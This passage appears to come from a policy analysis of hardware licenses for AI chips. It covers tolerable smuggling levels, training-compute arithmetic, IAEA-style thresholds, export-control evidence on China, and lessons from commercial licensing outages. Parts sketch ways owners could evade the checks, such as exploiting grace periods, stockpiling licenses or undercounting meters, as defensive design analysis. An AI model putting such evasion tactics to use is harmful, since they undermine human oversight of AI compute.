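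The fourth premise is therefore strongest for stolen keys and flawed firmware, where each additional chip costs the attacker almost nothing. For physical attacks, its strength depends on the cost per chip, which nobody has published for a protected AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but find it hard to estimate the cost of each further device. A government could get a better estimate by paying a laboratory to attack a few hundred protected chips and record how long each attack took and how many chips still worked afterwards.

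## How much leakage a chip license can bear

A regulator who knew the cost of bypassing the license on each chip could estimate how many chips would leak, but would still have to decide how many are too many. Leakage is tolerable as long as the scheme still achieves its purpose. A software vendor wants profit, and in the example with firms and students, it could let a quarter of its paying customers copy the software before perfect protection became more profitable. A chip regulator might want to slow a rival country's total computing, prevent any single very large training run, or keep chips away from a small dangerous group, and each goal allows a very different amount of leakage.

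The fifth premise of the argument against lenient licenses is that nobody can repair the harm once it is done. Even where that is true, the regulator can't infer from it how many chips would have to leak to cause serious harm.

### Harm that no bill can recover

A regulator that discovers a model trained on smuggled chips can at best seize the chips. The owner still has the model, and nobody can undo the training. The model is a file of numbers called weights, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why countries struggle to cooperate on AI, points out that anyone who has the file can copy it instantly. The paper contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require large enrichment plants and materials that inspectors can detect.

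Other uses of leaked chips have less permanent effects. If a company uses smuggled chips to run an existing chatbot, the service ends when the chips stop, so the leak matters only for the weeks before that. If the chips stop halfway through a training run, the owner has usually saved the unfinished model and can resume when it finds other chips, so the shutdown delays the training. Even after training ends, the owner needs chips to run the model, and losing them limits how much work the model can do.

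A regulator has to find leaked chips much sooner than a vendor has to find unlicensed copies, because a model is permanent once it has been trained. If an inspector visited data centers at random at the 31% yearly rate that Flexera's survey implied for Microsoft's audits, the chance of arriving during a particular 90-day training run would be less than one in ten.

### How many chips a training run takes

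The amount of computation in a training run is:

computation = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilization is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Chips used for training spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100, does about 2.3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days at 30% utilization. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 43,000 such chips to finish in that time, and a run of 10^25 would need about 4,300. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on their developers.

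If American companies exported two million such chips and 2% leaked, the 40,000 leaked chips could finish the 10^26 run in 96 days. The last column of the table shows how much leakage would supply each 90-day run if a single buyer collected every leaked chip.

| Size of run | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 90 days | Chips for a year | 90-day figure as a share of two million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
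| 10^25 operations | 12,900 | 4,300 | 1,060 | 0.2% |
| 10^26 operations | 129,000 | 43,000 | 10,600 | 2.1% |
| 10^27 operations | 1,290,000 | 430,000 | 106,000 | 21% |

The formula leaves out several things that could make the run harder. A utilization of 30% assumes fast connections between the chips. If slow connections cut it to 10%, the 10^26 run would need 129,000 chips. According to Ansari, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters only if they had both fast networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, which is 100,000 of these chips. At 30% utilization, a cluster could have been below that limit and still finished a 10^26 run in three months, although the order also had a separate limit for training runs.

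The run also needs electricity. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, 43,000 chips draw 86 megawatts. That is almost 600 times the average power Ansari reports for training BLOOM, an earlier language model. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center, but power use alone doesn't show whether it is training AI or running, say, climate simulations. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. The owner of smuggled chips also needs training data and people who have trained large models.

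Smuggled chips may also end up scattered across many buildings, which protects the regulator less if developers can train one model across distant sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the worst-case assumption that they can do so with very little loss. Rules for large data centers would then have to cover small ones too.

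Other factors left out of the estimate would make the run easier. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are much faster than the H100, and the US government's November 2026 rule on remote access counts about 200 of the most advanced ones as 800 H100s. By that conversion, fewer than 11,000 of those chips could do the 10^26 run in 90 days.

### A quantity and a deadline

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a tolerance of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", rather than requiring a country to account for every gram. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium,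 and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. These figures allow for the material that a bomb maker would lose in processing.

The IAEA also sets a deadline for detecting a loss, which should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the missing material into bomb parts, according to the agency's definition in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The deadline is about a month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. The agency assumes that the country has already built any secret plants it needs, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. It may accept a longer deadline if it has concluded that the country has no undeclared material.

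A chip regulator could set similar limits. If it wanted to prevent a 10^26 run, the significant quantity would be 43,000 chips and the deadline would be less than 90 days. Following the IAEA's cautious approach, it would assume that the buyer already had the building, power, network and staff, so it could not count on the requirements the formula omits to slow the buyer down.

Faster detection allows more leakage. If the regulator could find and stop the leaked chips within 30 days, a buyer would need 129,000 chips to finish before then. An operating license helps, because a chip whose check still works stops when its allowance runs out. But if the owner has defeated the check, the regulator has to persuade somebody to switch the chips off. If the cluster is in a hostile country, the regulator may find it in time and still be unable to stop it.

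The comparison has limits. Eight kilograms of plutonium makes about one bomb, but a single training run produces a model that its owner can copy any number of times. The amount of computation behind a given AI capability also falls as algorithms improve, so the regulator would have to revise its quantity regularly, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly. Ansari criticizes the European threshold because the law allows updates but gives no formula for making them.

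Harack and colleagues ask how certain a government must be that another is complying with an agreement. They imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a country's computing hardware, and conclude that there is no short answer to how much the other 20% matters. That depends on the agreement's purpose, but by the formula it also depends on how many chips the country has. If it has 200,000, the unseen fifth is 40,000 chips, nearly enough for a 10^26 run in 90 days. If it has 20,000, the unseen fifth is 4,000 chips, nearly enough for a 10^25 run in the same time.

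Harack and colleagues write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles came fairly close after years of negotiation, partly because it covered one narrow type of weapon. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it happens in software. Harack and colleagues disagree, at least about data centers, where they think governments could verify rules within a few years of serious effort. They argue that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Theirs is the stronger argument for large clusters, though it is weaker for a few servers in an office.

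### Slowing a rival

When a regulator wants to slow the growth of a rival country's total computing power, each leaked chip does about as much harm as the last, and a small leak does little harm. The regulator can measure the harm as the time the rival saves. Suppose the rival's stock of chips would double every year without smuggling. A leak that adds 50% to the stock then puts the rival seven months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

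Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI computing power, which implies that they added about 660,000 H100 equivalents to some 1.3 million from other sources. If a license had cut the smuggled total to 40,000, smuggling would have added only 3%, worth about two weeks. A regulator with this goal could reasonably accept a license that lets tens of thousands of chips through.

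In early October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found only "insignificant" diversion, very small compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae. On December 1, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a House committee under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to the committee's summary in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*.

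The leakage that governments and the media have found is a poor guide to the total. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2025 that American end-use inspections had historically covered less than 1% of goods. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At two kilowatts each, that would be about 750,000 chips.

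Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap consists largely of servers that arrive through other countries. Many are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI chips could explain. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and the trade figures don't show how many of the chips came under export controls. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100 equivalents, would have been worth more than three months to China under the same assumptions, which makes it hard for a government that wants to slow China down to call the leakage "insignificant."

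Nvidia's comparison with China's existing capacity is a better argument, because Chinese companies have several other sources of computing power, few of which an operating license would affect. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast discussion of the November rule, estimates that overseas data centers supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. The chips in those data centers would have valid operating licenses unless the regulator also asked who was renting them. This share can't necessarily be added to Epoch AI's third, since the two sources may count China's total differently.

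The November rule limits such rentals but doesn't apply inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, predicted on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies would move their rented computing from Malaysia to Virginia. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

The American government also authorized direct sales of almost 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data reported in the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Many of them never arrived. About 600,000 H200s, a close relative of the H100, were stuck in Hong Kong in November because China's government had not approved large-scale imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed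 H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in a quarter.

China also has chips of its own design. McGuire says Chinese companies illicitly had millions of them made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. An American regulator could not require an operating license for any of these chips.

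Chinese companies probably can't replace every smuggled chip with a rented or domestic one, since smugglers' customers pay far more than the normal price. If they could, even a perfect operating license wouldn't slow them down. Still, the regulator would gain little from reducing a small leak to zero while leaving much larger sources alone. A leak of 40,000 chips is less than 5% of the number the government authorized in those six months.

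Some advocates of export controls argue that raising the buyer's costs is enough, and for this goal they are largely right. Suppose a Chinese company has $10 billion to spend on chips. At $30,000 each, it can buy 333,000. If smuggling and unlocking raise the price to $50,000, it can buy only 200,000, or 40% fewer, even if the license blocks no purchases. The reduction is smaller if the company's government covers the difference in price.

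### Preventing one very large run

If a regulator wants to prevent any single large training run, leaked chips do little harm until one buyer has nearly enough for the run, and then a few thousand more can matter a great deal. A 2% leak from two million chips might be harmless if 20 unconnected buyers received 2,000 chips each. None could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than five years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. But each could finish a 10^25 run in a little over six months, so a regulator who set the limit there could not tolerate the same leak.

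It is safest for a regulator to assume that one buyer will get most of the leaked chips, because a government could collect them from all 20 buyers or a broker could buy them for a single customer. The regulator would then have to keep total leakage well below 43,000 chips to prevent a 10^26 run, and below 4,300 to prevent a 10^25 run.

A license on American chips can't achieve this goal against China. China already has more than a million H100 equivalents from other sources, many times the computing power that a 10^26 run needs. In May 2026 the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, citing Reuters, reported that the approved sales would let a single Chinese customer buy up to 75,000 H200s. At the same speed and utilization as before, those chips could do a 10^26 run in less than two months.

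Some Chinese developers seem to have already trained large models on banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell hardware. Blackwell chips in a rented data center abroad would presumably leave the same patterns, so the study is evidence that the developers had access to the chips, but not necessarily that the chips were smuggled.

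Preventing a run makes more sense against a country or company with no other large supply of chips, or under a treaty whose members put licenses on all their chips. Any older chips without a license check would then count as leakage. If a treaty member had 30,000 of them, at most 13,000 more could leak before a 10^26 run became possible.

The November rule already contains a small tolerance of this kind. Large data-center owners outside the United States may rent the equivalent of about 800 H100s to Chinese companies without applying for a license. Those chips could do about 7.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is less than 10^25. But a company that rented 800 from each of ten owners could finish a 10^25 run in seven weeks, so the tolerance works only if the government adds up each company's rentals across data centers.

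### Why the allowance shrinks

A leakage limit that is safe today may not be safe in three years. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^25 in a little more than three years. The leak that could supply it would fall from 2% of two million chips to 0.2%.

Sytsma (2026) puts this problem in an economic framework in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report published in August. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls and more actors find the capability worth acquiring. More actors come to want it than a government is willing to let have it, and the government has to restrain the rest. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes them.

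A hypothetical example shows how long higher costs can delay the failure of controls. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today, ten actors would pay that, and the government accepts all ten having it. Suppose also that the cost halves every year and that each halving doubles the number of interested actors. After three years, 80 actors want the capability, and the government has to restrain 70 of them. If it can restrain only 50, its controls fail during the third year. A license that quadrupled the cost for unauthorized buyers would delay the failure by two years, and one that doubled it would delay it by one.

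Leakage matters in this example only because it makes unauthorized computing cheaper. A license that smugglers can defeat only at great expense still delays them, but a scalable break removes most of the extra cost at once and ends the delay.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools can contain a capability for a limited time but may not do so permanently. Governments can extend that time by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Operating licenses have this advantage over inspections, because signing another license costs almost nothing while inspecting another data center requires another trip. Sytsma recommends using the time to protect society against misuse, particularly by controlling the other inputs that turn an AI capability into harm.

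### Keeping chips from a small group

A small group that wants to do harm with AI may not need to train a large model. If it can download a capable one, it may need only one or a few servers to run it. A server typically has eight chips, which would cost $400,000 at $50,000 each. A leak of 40,000 chips would fill 5,000 servers. Even a 0.1% leak, or 2,000 chips, would fill 250 servers, though it would be too small for a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. The group would need to find only one seller.

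A license would still make the group's task harder, because a small buyer is the least able to pay for an attack on the chip and would have to trust a smuggler to supply chips that keep working. But the group could get around the license by renting a licensed chip under a false name or using an older chip that has no license check.

Controls on the models themselves would therefore matter more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes tighter security at AI companies and rules on releasing weights. If leading developers also kept their methods secret, it says, outsiders would have to rely on open-source knowledge, perhaps several months behind. It also says that company security would probably not stop a well-funded state, but that such a state could guard against further spread of what it stole.

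Outsiders can also gain capability without stealing any weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. CNAS (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese organizations doing this on a large scale. A chip license could limit the training that follows, but not the collection of answers.

A regulator who relied on chip licenses alone to stop a small group could tolerate almost no leakage, and even a license with no leakage might fail. Sytsma's advice to control the other inputs is best suited to stopping such a group. A group that wanted to make a biological weapon, for example, would still need materials and laboratory equipment, and those may remain scarce after the model is easy to get.

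## Reliability practices that carry over from commercial licensing

Reducing leakage tends to increase false lockouts, but many false lockouts add no security, so even a regulator that can accept very little leakage has little reason to accept those. If the office that signs licenses breaks down, smugglers who have defeated the check are unaffected, and most others weren't getting licenses anyway. The outage does stop the chips of smugglers who obtain licenses by lying about the chips' location, but only until licensing resumes for everyone. Nearly all the damage falls on honest owners.

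A strict check has to reject forged, reused and unauthorized licenses. Delivering genuine licenses on time is a separate task that commercial vendors have handled for decades, though not always reliably.

### What an hour of lockout costs

An honest owner whose chips stop loses at least the cost of renting the same chips. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, the owner of 100,000 locked chips loses $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. Market prices in October 2026 were somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two measures, an index of completed rentals and the median of 36 advertised rates. Year-long contracts were cheaper earlier in the year, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

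| Price used | One chip, per hour | 100,000 chips, per hour | 100,000 chips, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $235,000 | $5.6 million |
| Illustrative price | $2.50 | $250,000 | $6.0 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $274,000 | $6.6 million |
| Advertised rates, October 2026 | $3.53 | $353,000 | $8.5 million |

Chip rental prices change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%. A regulator's January estimate of the cost of a lockout would have been far too low by autumn.

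The rent on a locked chip also understates the loss when chips work together. A training run usually needs all its chips at once, so one locked chip can leave thousands idle until the operator swaps in a spare. A Meta run on 16,000 H100s stopped almost nine times a day, and at that scale each idle hour costs about $44,000.

One way to set a reliability standard for license checks is to let false lockouts add at most 1% to the interruptions Meta had. The checks could then wrongly stop the run about once every 12 days, which across 16,000 chips means one false lockout per chip every 500 years. If each chip renews its license weekly, only one renewal in about 26,000 may fail. The standard is much harder to meet in Petrie's later design, where each security block renews separately. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and all of them must work, only one block renewal in about 260 million may fail.

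### Three commercial failures

On a Friday afternoon in August 2007, Windows Genuine Advantage, Microsoft's program for checking whether copies of Windows were licensed, began to reject genuine ones. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that staff had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers, which did not yet have a related change to the way they decrypted product keys. Withdrawing the code fixed activation, the step that unlocks a new copy, in under 30 minutes. Microsoft expected this to fix the checks on copies already in use as well, but they kept failing, and the company's monitoring did not detect the problem.

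The fault lasted almost 20 hours and affected fewer than 12,000 computers, according to Microsoft's *update on validation issues*. These computers lost some visual effects and optional updates, and displayed a message that their copy of Windows was not genuine. Owners had to run the check again to clear it. One commenter on Microsoft's blog, a software developer in Germany, wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his license key.

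Microsoft had designed the system to pass every copy if the servers went down. That didn't help here because the servers were running but returned wrong results. Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown* reports that Microsoft had already acknowledged a similar fault in October 2006.

A chip regulator could make the same mistake by signing licenses with a new key before the chips had firmware containing the matching public key. Every chip would reject its next license while the regulator's servers appeared healthy. To catch this early, the regulator could keep a few test chips for each model and firmware version and load every new batch of licenses onto them first. It should also rehearse withdrawing a faulty change and use the test chips to confirm that the withdrawal worked.

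The second failure came a year later, in VMware's ESX, software that runs several virtual machines on one server. On August 12, 2008, customers who had installed the latest update found that their virtual machines wouldn't start. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the failure to a time limit that the company had mistakenly left switched on in the finished product. The license expired when a server's clock reached midnight, according to a letter from the chief executive in Redmond Channel Partner's *VMwares Updates Cause Problems CEO Apologizes* (2008). VMware said many customers had reported the problem but did not give a number.

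Virtual machines already running continued to work, according to eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008), but customers could not move them between servers. Some administrators solved the problem by setting their clocks back two days, which VMware warned could break databases and mail servers. The company aimed to release a patch by 6 p.m. Pacific that day and said it was closing a gap in its testing.

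A tester who set the clock forward a few weeks would have found the fault before VMware's customers did. Chip licenses would be easy to test in a similar way, because the regulator can sign a license for any amount of work. If each license allowed one minute of work, a test chip could go through three years of weekly renewals in under three hours. This would also reveal problems that occur only after many renewals, such as the chip running out of memory for used licenses.

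The third failure stopped every Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, on March 7, 2018. PC Gamer's *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users* (2018) attributes it to an expired certificate, a signed file, valid until a set date, that Oculus used to prove that software came from the company. Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018) reports that the expired certificate also kept Oculus from sending the repair through its normal automatic updates. Oculus (2018) told customers by email that they had to download a patch and run it by hand. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus rifts stop working* (2018), the patch came about 20 hours after the company first acknowledged the problem. Oculus gave $15 in store credit to everyone who had recently used a Rift.

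The simplest precaution is to list every key and certificate the system depends on, with its expiry date and the person who must replace it. An automatic warning should go out months before each date. The more important precaution is to keep the means of repair separate from the license check, because a chip that has used up its allowance must still accept a new license and new firmware. In Petrie's design, a halted chip does accept a new license, but the software that fetches licenses over the internet would probably rely on ordinary certificates, which expire.

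### Renewing early and warning the owner

Each of the three repairs took, or was due to take, about 18 to 20 hours. At October's rental price, 20 hours without 100,000 chips would cost $5.5 million. If the chips already have permission to keep working during the repair, that cost is zero.

Suppose a chip can store 14 days of permission and its owner's software requests another seven days when seven remain. The chip then keeps working through any outage at the license issuer that is shorter than seven days, even one that begins just before the request. Seven days is more than eight times as long as the Microsoft and Oculus repairs took, but it may still be too short for a nontechnical disruption, such as a court order or a budget dispute that closes a government agency. The margin has to be limited because a thief could also use the stored permission.

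Switching a chip off can also use up the 14 days early, because Petrie's basic design doesn't keep a partly used license. A chip with two seven-day licenses could lose almost a week in one repair. Daily licenses would limit the loss to a day, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. If every license uses one bit, weekly licenses need 156 bits over three years and daily ones need 1,095. Future chips could avoid the problem with protected memory that preserves the meter's reading when the power goes off.

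Petrie's fallback design, in which a chip needs fresh approval every time it starts, is much less reliable. If a chip restarts while the issuer is down, it stops working immediately, however recently it renewed. A power cut at a data center during an issuer outage could therefore lock out the whole site.

Staggered renewal dates limit the damage from a bad batch of licenses. If a seventh of the chips renew each day and the regulator discovers the fault within a day, only about a seventh of the chips will receive a faulty license. The others have time to wait for a good one. But chips that train one model together should renew together, so the regulator should stagger dates between clusters and not within them. If the dates within a cluster were spread over the week, the first license to expire would stop the whole run, so a ten-day outage would always interrupt it. With a shared date, the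 chance of an interruption would be three in seven.

A warning reduces the cost of a lockout. A sudden halt destroys the work a training run has done since it last saved the model. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves every hour, an unannounced halt destroys half an hour of work on average, worth $137,000. Petrie's chip gives no warning, but if the owner's software can read the meter, it can save the model a few minutes before the halt, much as Maya gives its users ten minutes to save their drawings. Reading the meter doesn't extend the allowance, so a smuggler gains no extra computing time.

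A regulator could also test the whole system before the system can stop any chips. CNAS notes that governments need not use these features as soon as chips have them. For the first months, a chip could record when it would have stopped but keep working. If 100,000 chips renewed weekly for three weeks without a single false lockout, the regulator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100,000, well under the one in 26,000 that Meta's run suggests.

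### Practices that can also help an attacker

Other reliability measures make attacks easier. Having several license issuers protects owners if one fails, but it also gives thieves more keys to steal. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, using three issuers that can each sign alone raises the chance of at least one theft to 14%. Requiring signatures from two of the three issuers avoids most of this risk and still lets the chips renew their licenses when one issuer is down.

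Most of the backup can come from machines that hold no signing keys. Petrie suggests that chip makers could distribute approved licenses from their existing servers, with the regulator only signing them. Each signed license works on one chip, so a thief who stole licenses from a server could not use them on smuggled chips. There could be dozens of these servers, and a data center without an internet connection could email its chips' identity numbers. Operators should stagger software updates across the issuers and servers, because a faulty release installed everywhere at once could stop them all.

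Firmware updates are a harder case, because an owner can't go back from a faulty release once the minimum version has risen. The manufacturer could release the new firmware first and raise the minimum two weeks later, once the firmware had worked on many chips. Owners could keep running the old release and exploiting any flaw in it for those two weeks, after which the regulator would refuse further licenses to chips that hadn't updated. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer might have to raise the minimum immediately and accept the risk of a bad update.

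Clock errors pose a similar problem. Petrie proposes that chips take several readings of their own use and compare them, so that an owner can't make a chip undercount its use by tampering with one signal. A mismatch would have to trigger a penalty, such as discarding the remaining allowance. But if 100,000 chips compare readings once a minute, they make 144 million comparisons a day. Even if the chance of a false mismatch were one in a billion, about one legitimate chip a week would be locked out, or at least lose its current license. The chip could instead ignore differences below 1% and act only after several larger ones in a row. An attacker who stayed just under 1% would gain less than two hours on a seven-day license.

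The riskiest measure is an emergency override. When asked during the 2008 failure whether it could quickly release a patch that opened a "licensing backdoor" for stranded customers, VMware replied that its code had none. A chip regulator should be able to say the same, because by creating a secret code that switched off the check on every chip, it would introduce a scalable break.

Honest owners still need emergency support at night. During a 2007 fault, Microsoft's support staff told some customers that it might last until Tuesday, but it ended on Saturday morning. A regulator could staff an emergency desk that can issue ordinary signed licenses, each for one chip and for at most three days. If a smuggler tricked the desk into licensing 100,000 chips for three days, he would gain 300,000 chip-days, about 8% of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. Limiting how many chips the desk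 can license, and how often each owner can use it, would reduce this further. Two people should approve each request, and a later inspection should confirm that the chips were where the owner said.

### The objection to any off switch

Some critics argue that the ability to disable chips is dangerous however well a regulator runs it. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made this case in August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He wrote that building one into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point whose failure could disable hospital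 scanners, air-traffic systems and much else.

His historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the government's access made users trust it less.

Nvidia had an interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If two million chips relied on the same issuers and all the chips stopped, the lost computing would cost about $130 million a day at October's rental price. A 1% annual chance of a week-long halt would cost an average of less than $5 a chip each year, which is trivial for a $30,000 product. That average is misleading because the losses would all come at once and some of the chips might be running services people need.

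Reber's post criticized switches that someone could operate remotely and without the user's knowledge. An operating license needs neither feature. CNAS argues that these mechanisms require no secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that they belong mainly on data-center AI chips, which would leave out most of the devices on Nvidia's list. Buyers would know about the license before they paid. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) goes further and proposes mechanisms with completely open designs that every party could inspect.

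An offline license also gives a hacker no shutdown command to send. Someone who took over every issuer could refuse new licenses, but chips with a 14-day reserve would keep running for at least a week, which gives the regulator time to recover. A hacker who stole the signing keys could let unauthorized chips run but could not use those keys to stop the others. The Clipper Chip comparison is weak for a similar reason, because its keys opened private messages, while a license key doesn't reveal anything about what a chip computes. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both systems rely on a government to protect a few very valuable keys.

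The license check would still add code to the chip, and a mistake in that code could stop the chip or let an attacker in. Owners already face some of this risk, because the chip runs firmware signed by its manufacturer, and a faulty or malicious release could disable it. The added risk depends on how much code the check adds and how thoroughly independent testers examine it.

These replies deal with accidents and hackers, but not with a government that stops the chips on purpose. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls the ability to track and disable AI chips an enormous transfer of power to America, and doubts that other countries would accept it. If Washington refused to renew a foreign bank's licenses in a trade dispute, early renewal would not help, and the bank would have at most 14 days to find other chips.

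Dividing the signing keys among several governments would make such a refusal harder. The flexHEG proposal aims for this kind of multilateral control, but if a license needed two of three signatures, two allied governments could still cut off a customer by both refusing to sign. A foreign buyer who finds that risk too high can buy from another maker whose chips have no license check, if those chips are good enough for its work. Each such sale reduces the share of the world's chips that the regulator controls.

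## What replaces grace periods and self-reporting on AI chips

A chip regulator cannot adopt the grace periods and self-reporting that commercial licensors allow, because these practices would permit unauthorized computing that the regulator could never undo. It needs other ways to keep honest owners' chips working during an outage and to find out where chips are.

### What a grace period would give away

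Microsoft's volume activation lets a computer run for 180 days after its last contact with the license server. If AI chips had the same 180 days and one buyer diverted 100,000 of them, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilization before they stopped. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. That run held the record in September 2025 and still did in the second half of 2026. But developers don't have to publish such figures, and the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs have probably taken place.

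The buyer in this example could exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations without breaking the license check, because even a seven-day grace period would allow 1.8 × 10^25.

| Chips one buyer diverts | 7 days | 14 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

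The number of days a regulator can allow therefore depends on how many chips one buyer could collect. To keep a buyer below 10^26 operations, it could allow about 38 days for 100,000 chips, but fewer than four days for a million.

Few software customers abuse a grace period, but every smuggler would use the full period, since that only requires unplugging a network cable.

### Permission issued in advance

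A compute allowance that the regulator issues in advance replaces grace periods and self-reporting. If somebody steals the chip, an allowance leaks as much compute as a grace period of the same length. But the regulator sets the allowance for each chip and can ask for evidence before issuing the next one.

The 10^15 clock cycles in Petrie's example license last 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Slowing the chip down makes the license last longer but doesn't add cycles. However, a buyer who reaches 60% utilization gets twice as much computation from the same license as one at 30%, so a cautious regulator would base the allowance on the highest utilization it thinks possible.

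The 14-day reserve that protects honest owners from outages would let 100,000 stolen chips do 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That may be acceptable if the regulator is worried about runs of 10^26 operations. But a government that seized a million licensed chips in its country could do 3.6 × 10^26, so the regulator would have to give those chips a shorter reserve and accept a higher risk of false lockouts.

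Existing chips may have too little secure memory to record many short licenses, so Petrie suggests larger allowances for them. If each license used one bit, a chip with 50 spare bits would need licenses lasting 22 days to cover three years. If a buyer diverted 100,000 such chips just after each had started a new license, the chips could do 5.7 × 10^25 operations before those licenses expired.

Owners could also stockpile licenses. Suppose the regulator sends every chip a license each week, but an owner runs its chips only half the time. After a year, each chip has 26 unused licenses. If the regulator then stops issuing them, all the chips can keep running for another 182 days, about as long as Microsoft's grace period.

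Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it gets more. A chip that has been off for six months then gets no new ones, and the owner's stock of licenses never grows beyond the reserve the regulator chose.

The statement might also have to cover the meter. If a later design kept the meter reading when the power went off, an owner could restart the chip 26 times, load a license each time, and truthfully report all 26 as used while the meter held six months of work. An expiry date would also prevent stockpiling, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. Petrie and Aarne list such a clock among the requirements for their more secure design.

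### Checking what owners report

Current rules on AI computing rely on self-reporting. Ansari points out that the European Union's threshold and the revoked American order both depended on figures supplied by developers, and neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check them. Companies within reach of the law sometimes falsify evidence of compliance. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed.

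Attestation can replace part of the customer's report by confirming a chip's firmware and the licenses it has used. It cannot confirm where the chip is or who is using it, so a smuggled chip with genuine firmware would produce the same valid attestation in Shanghai as in Singapore.

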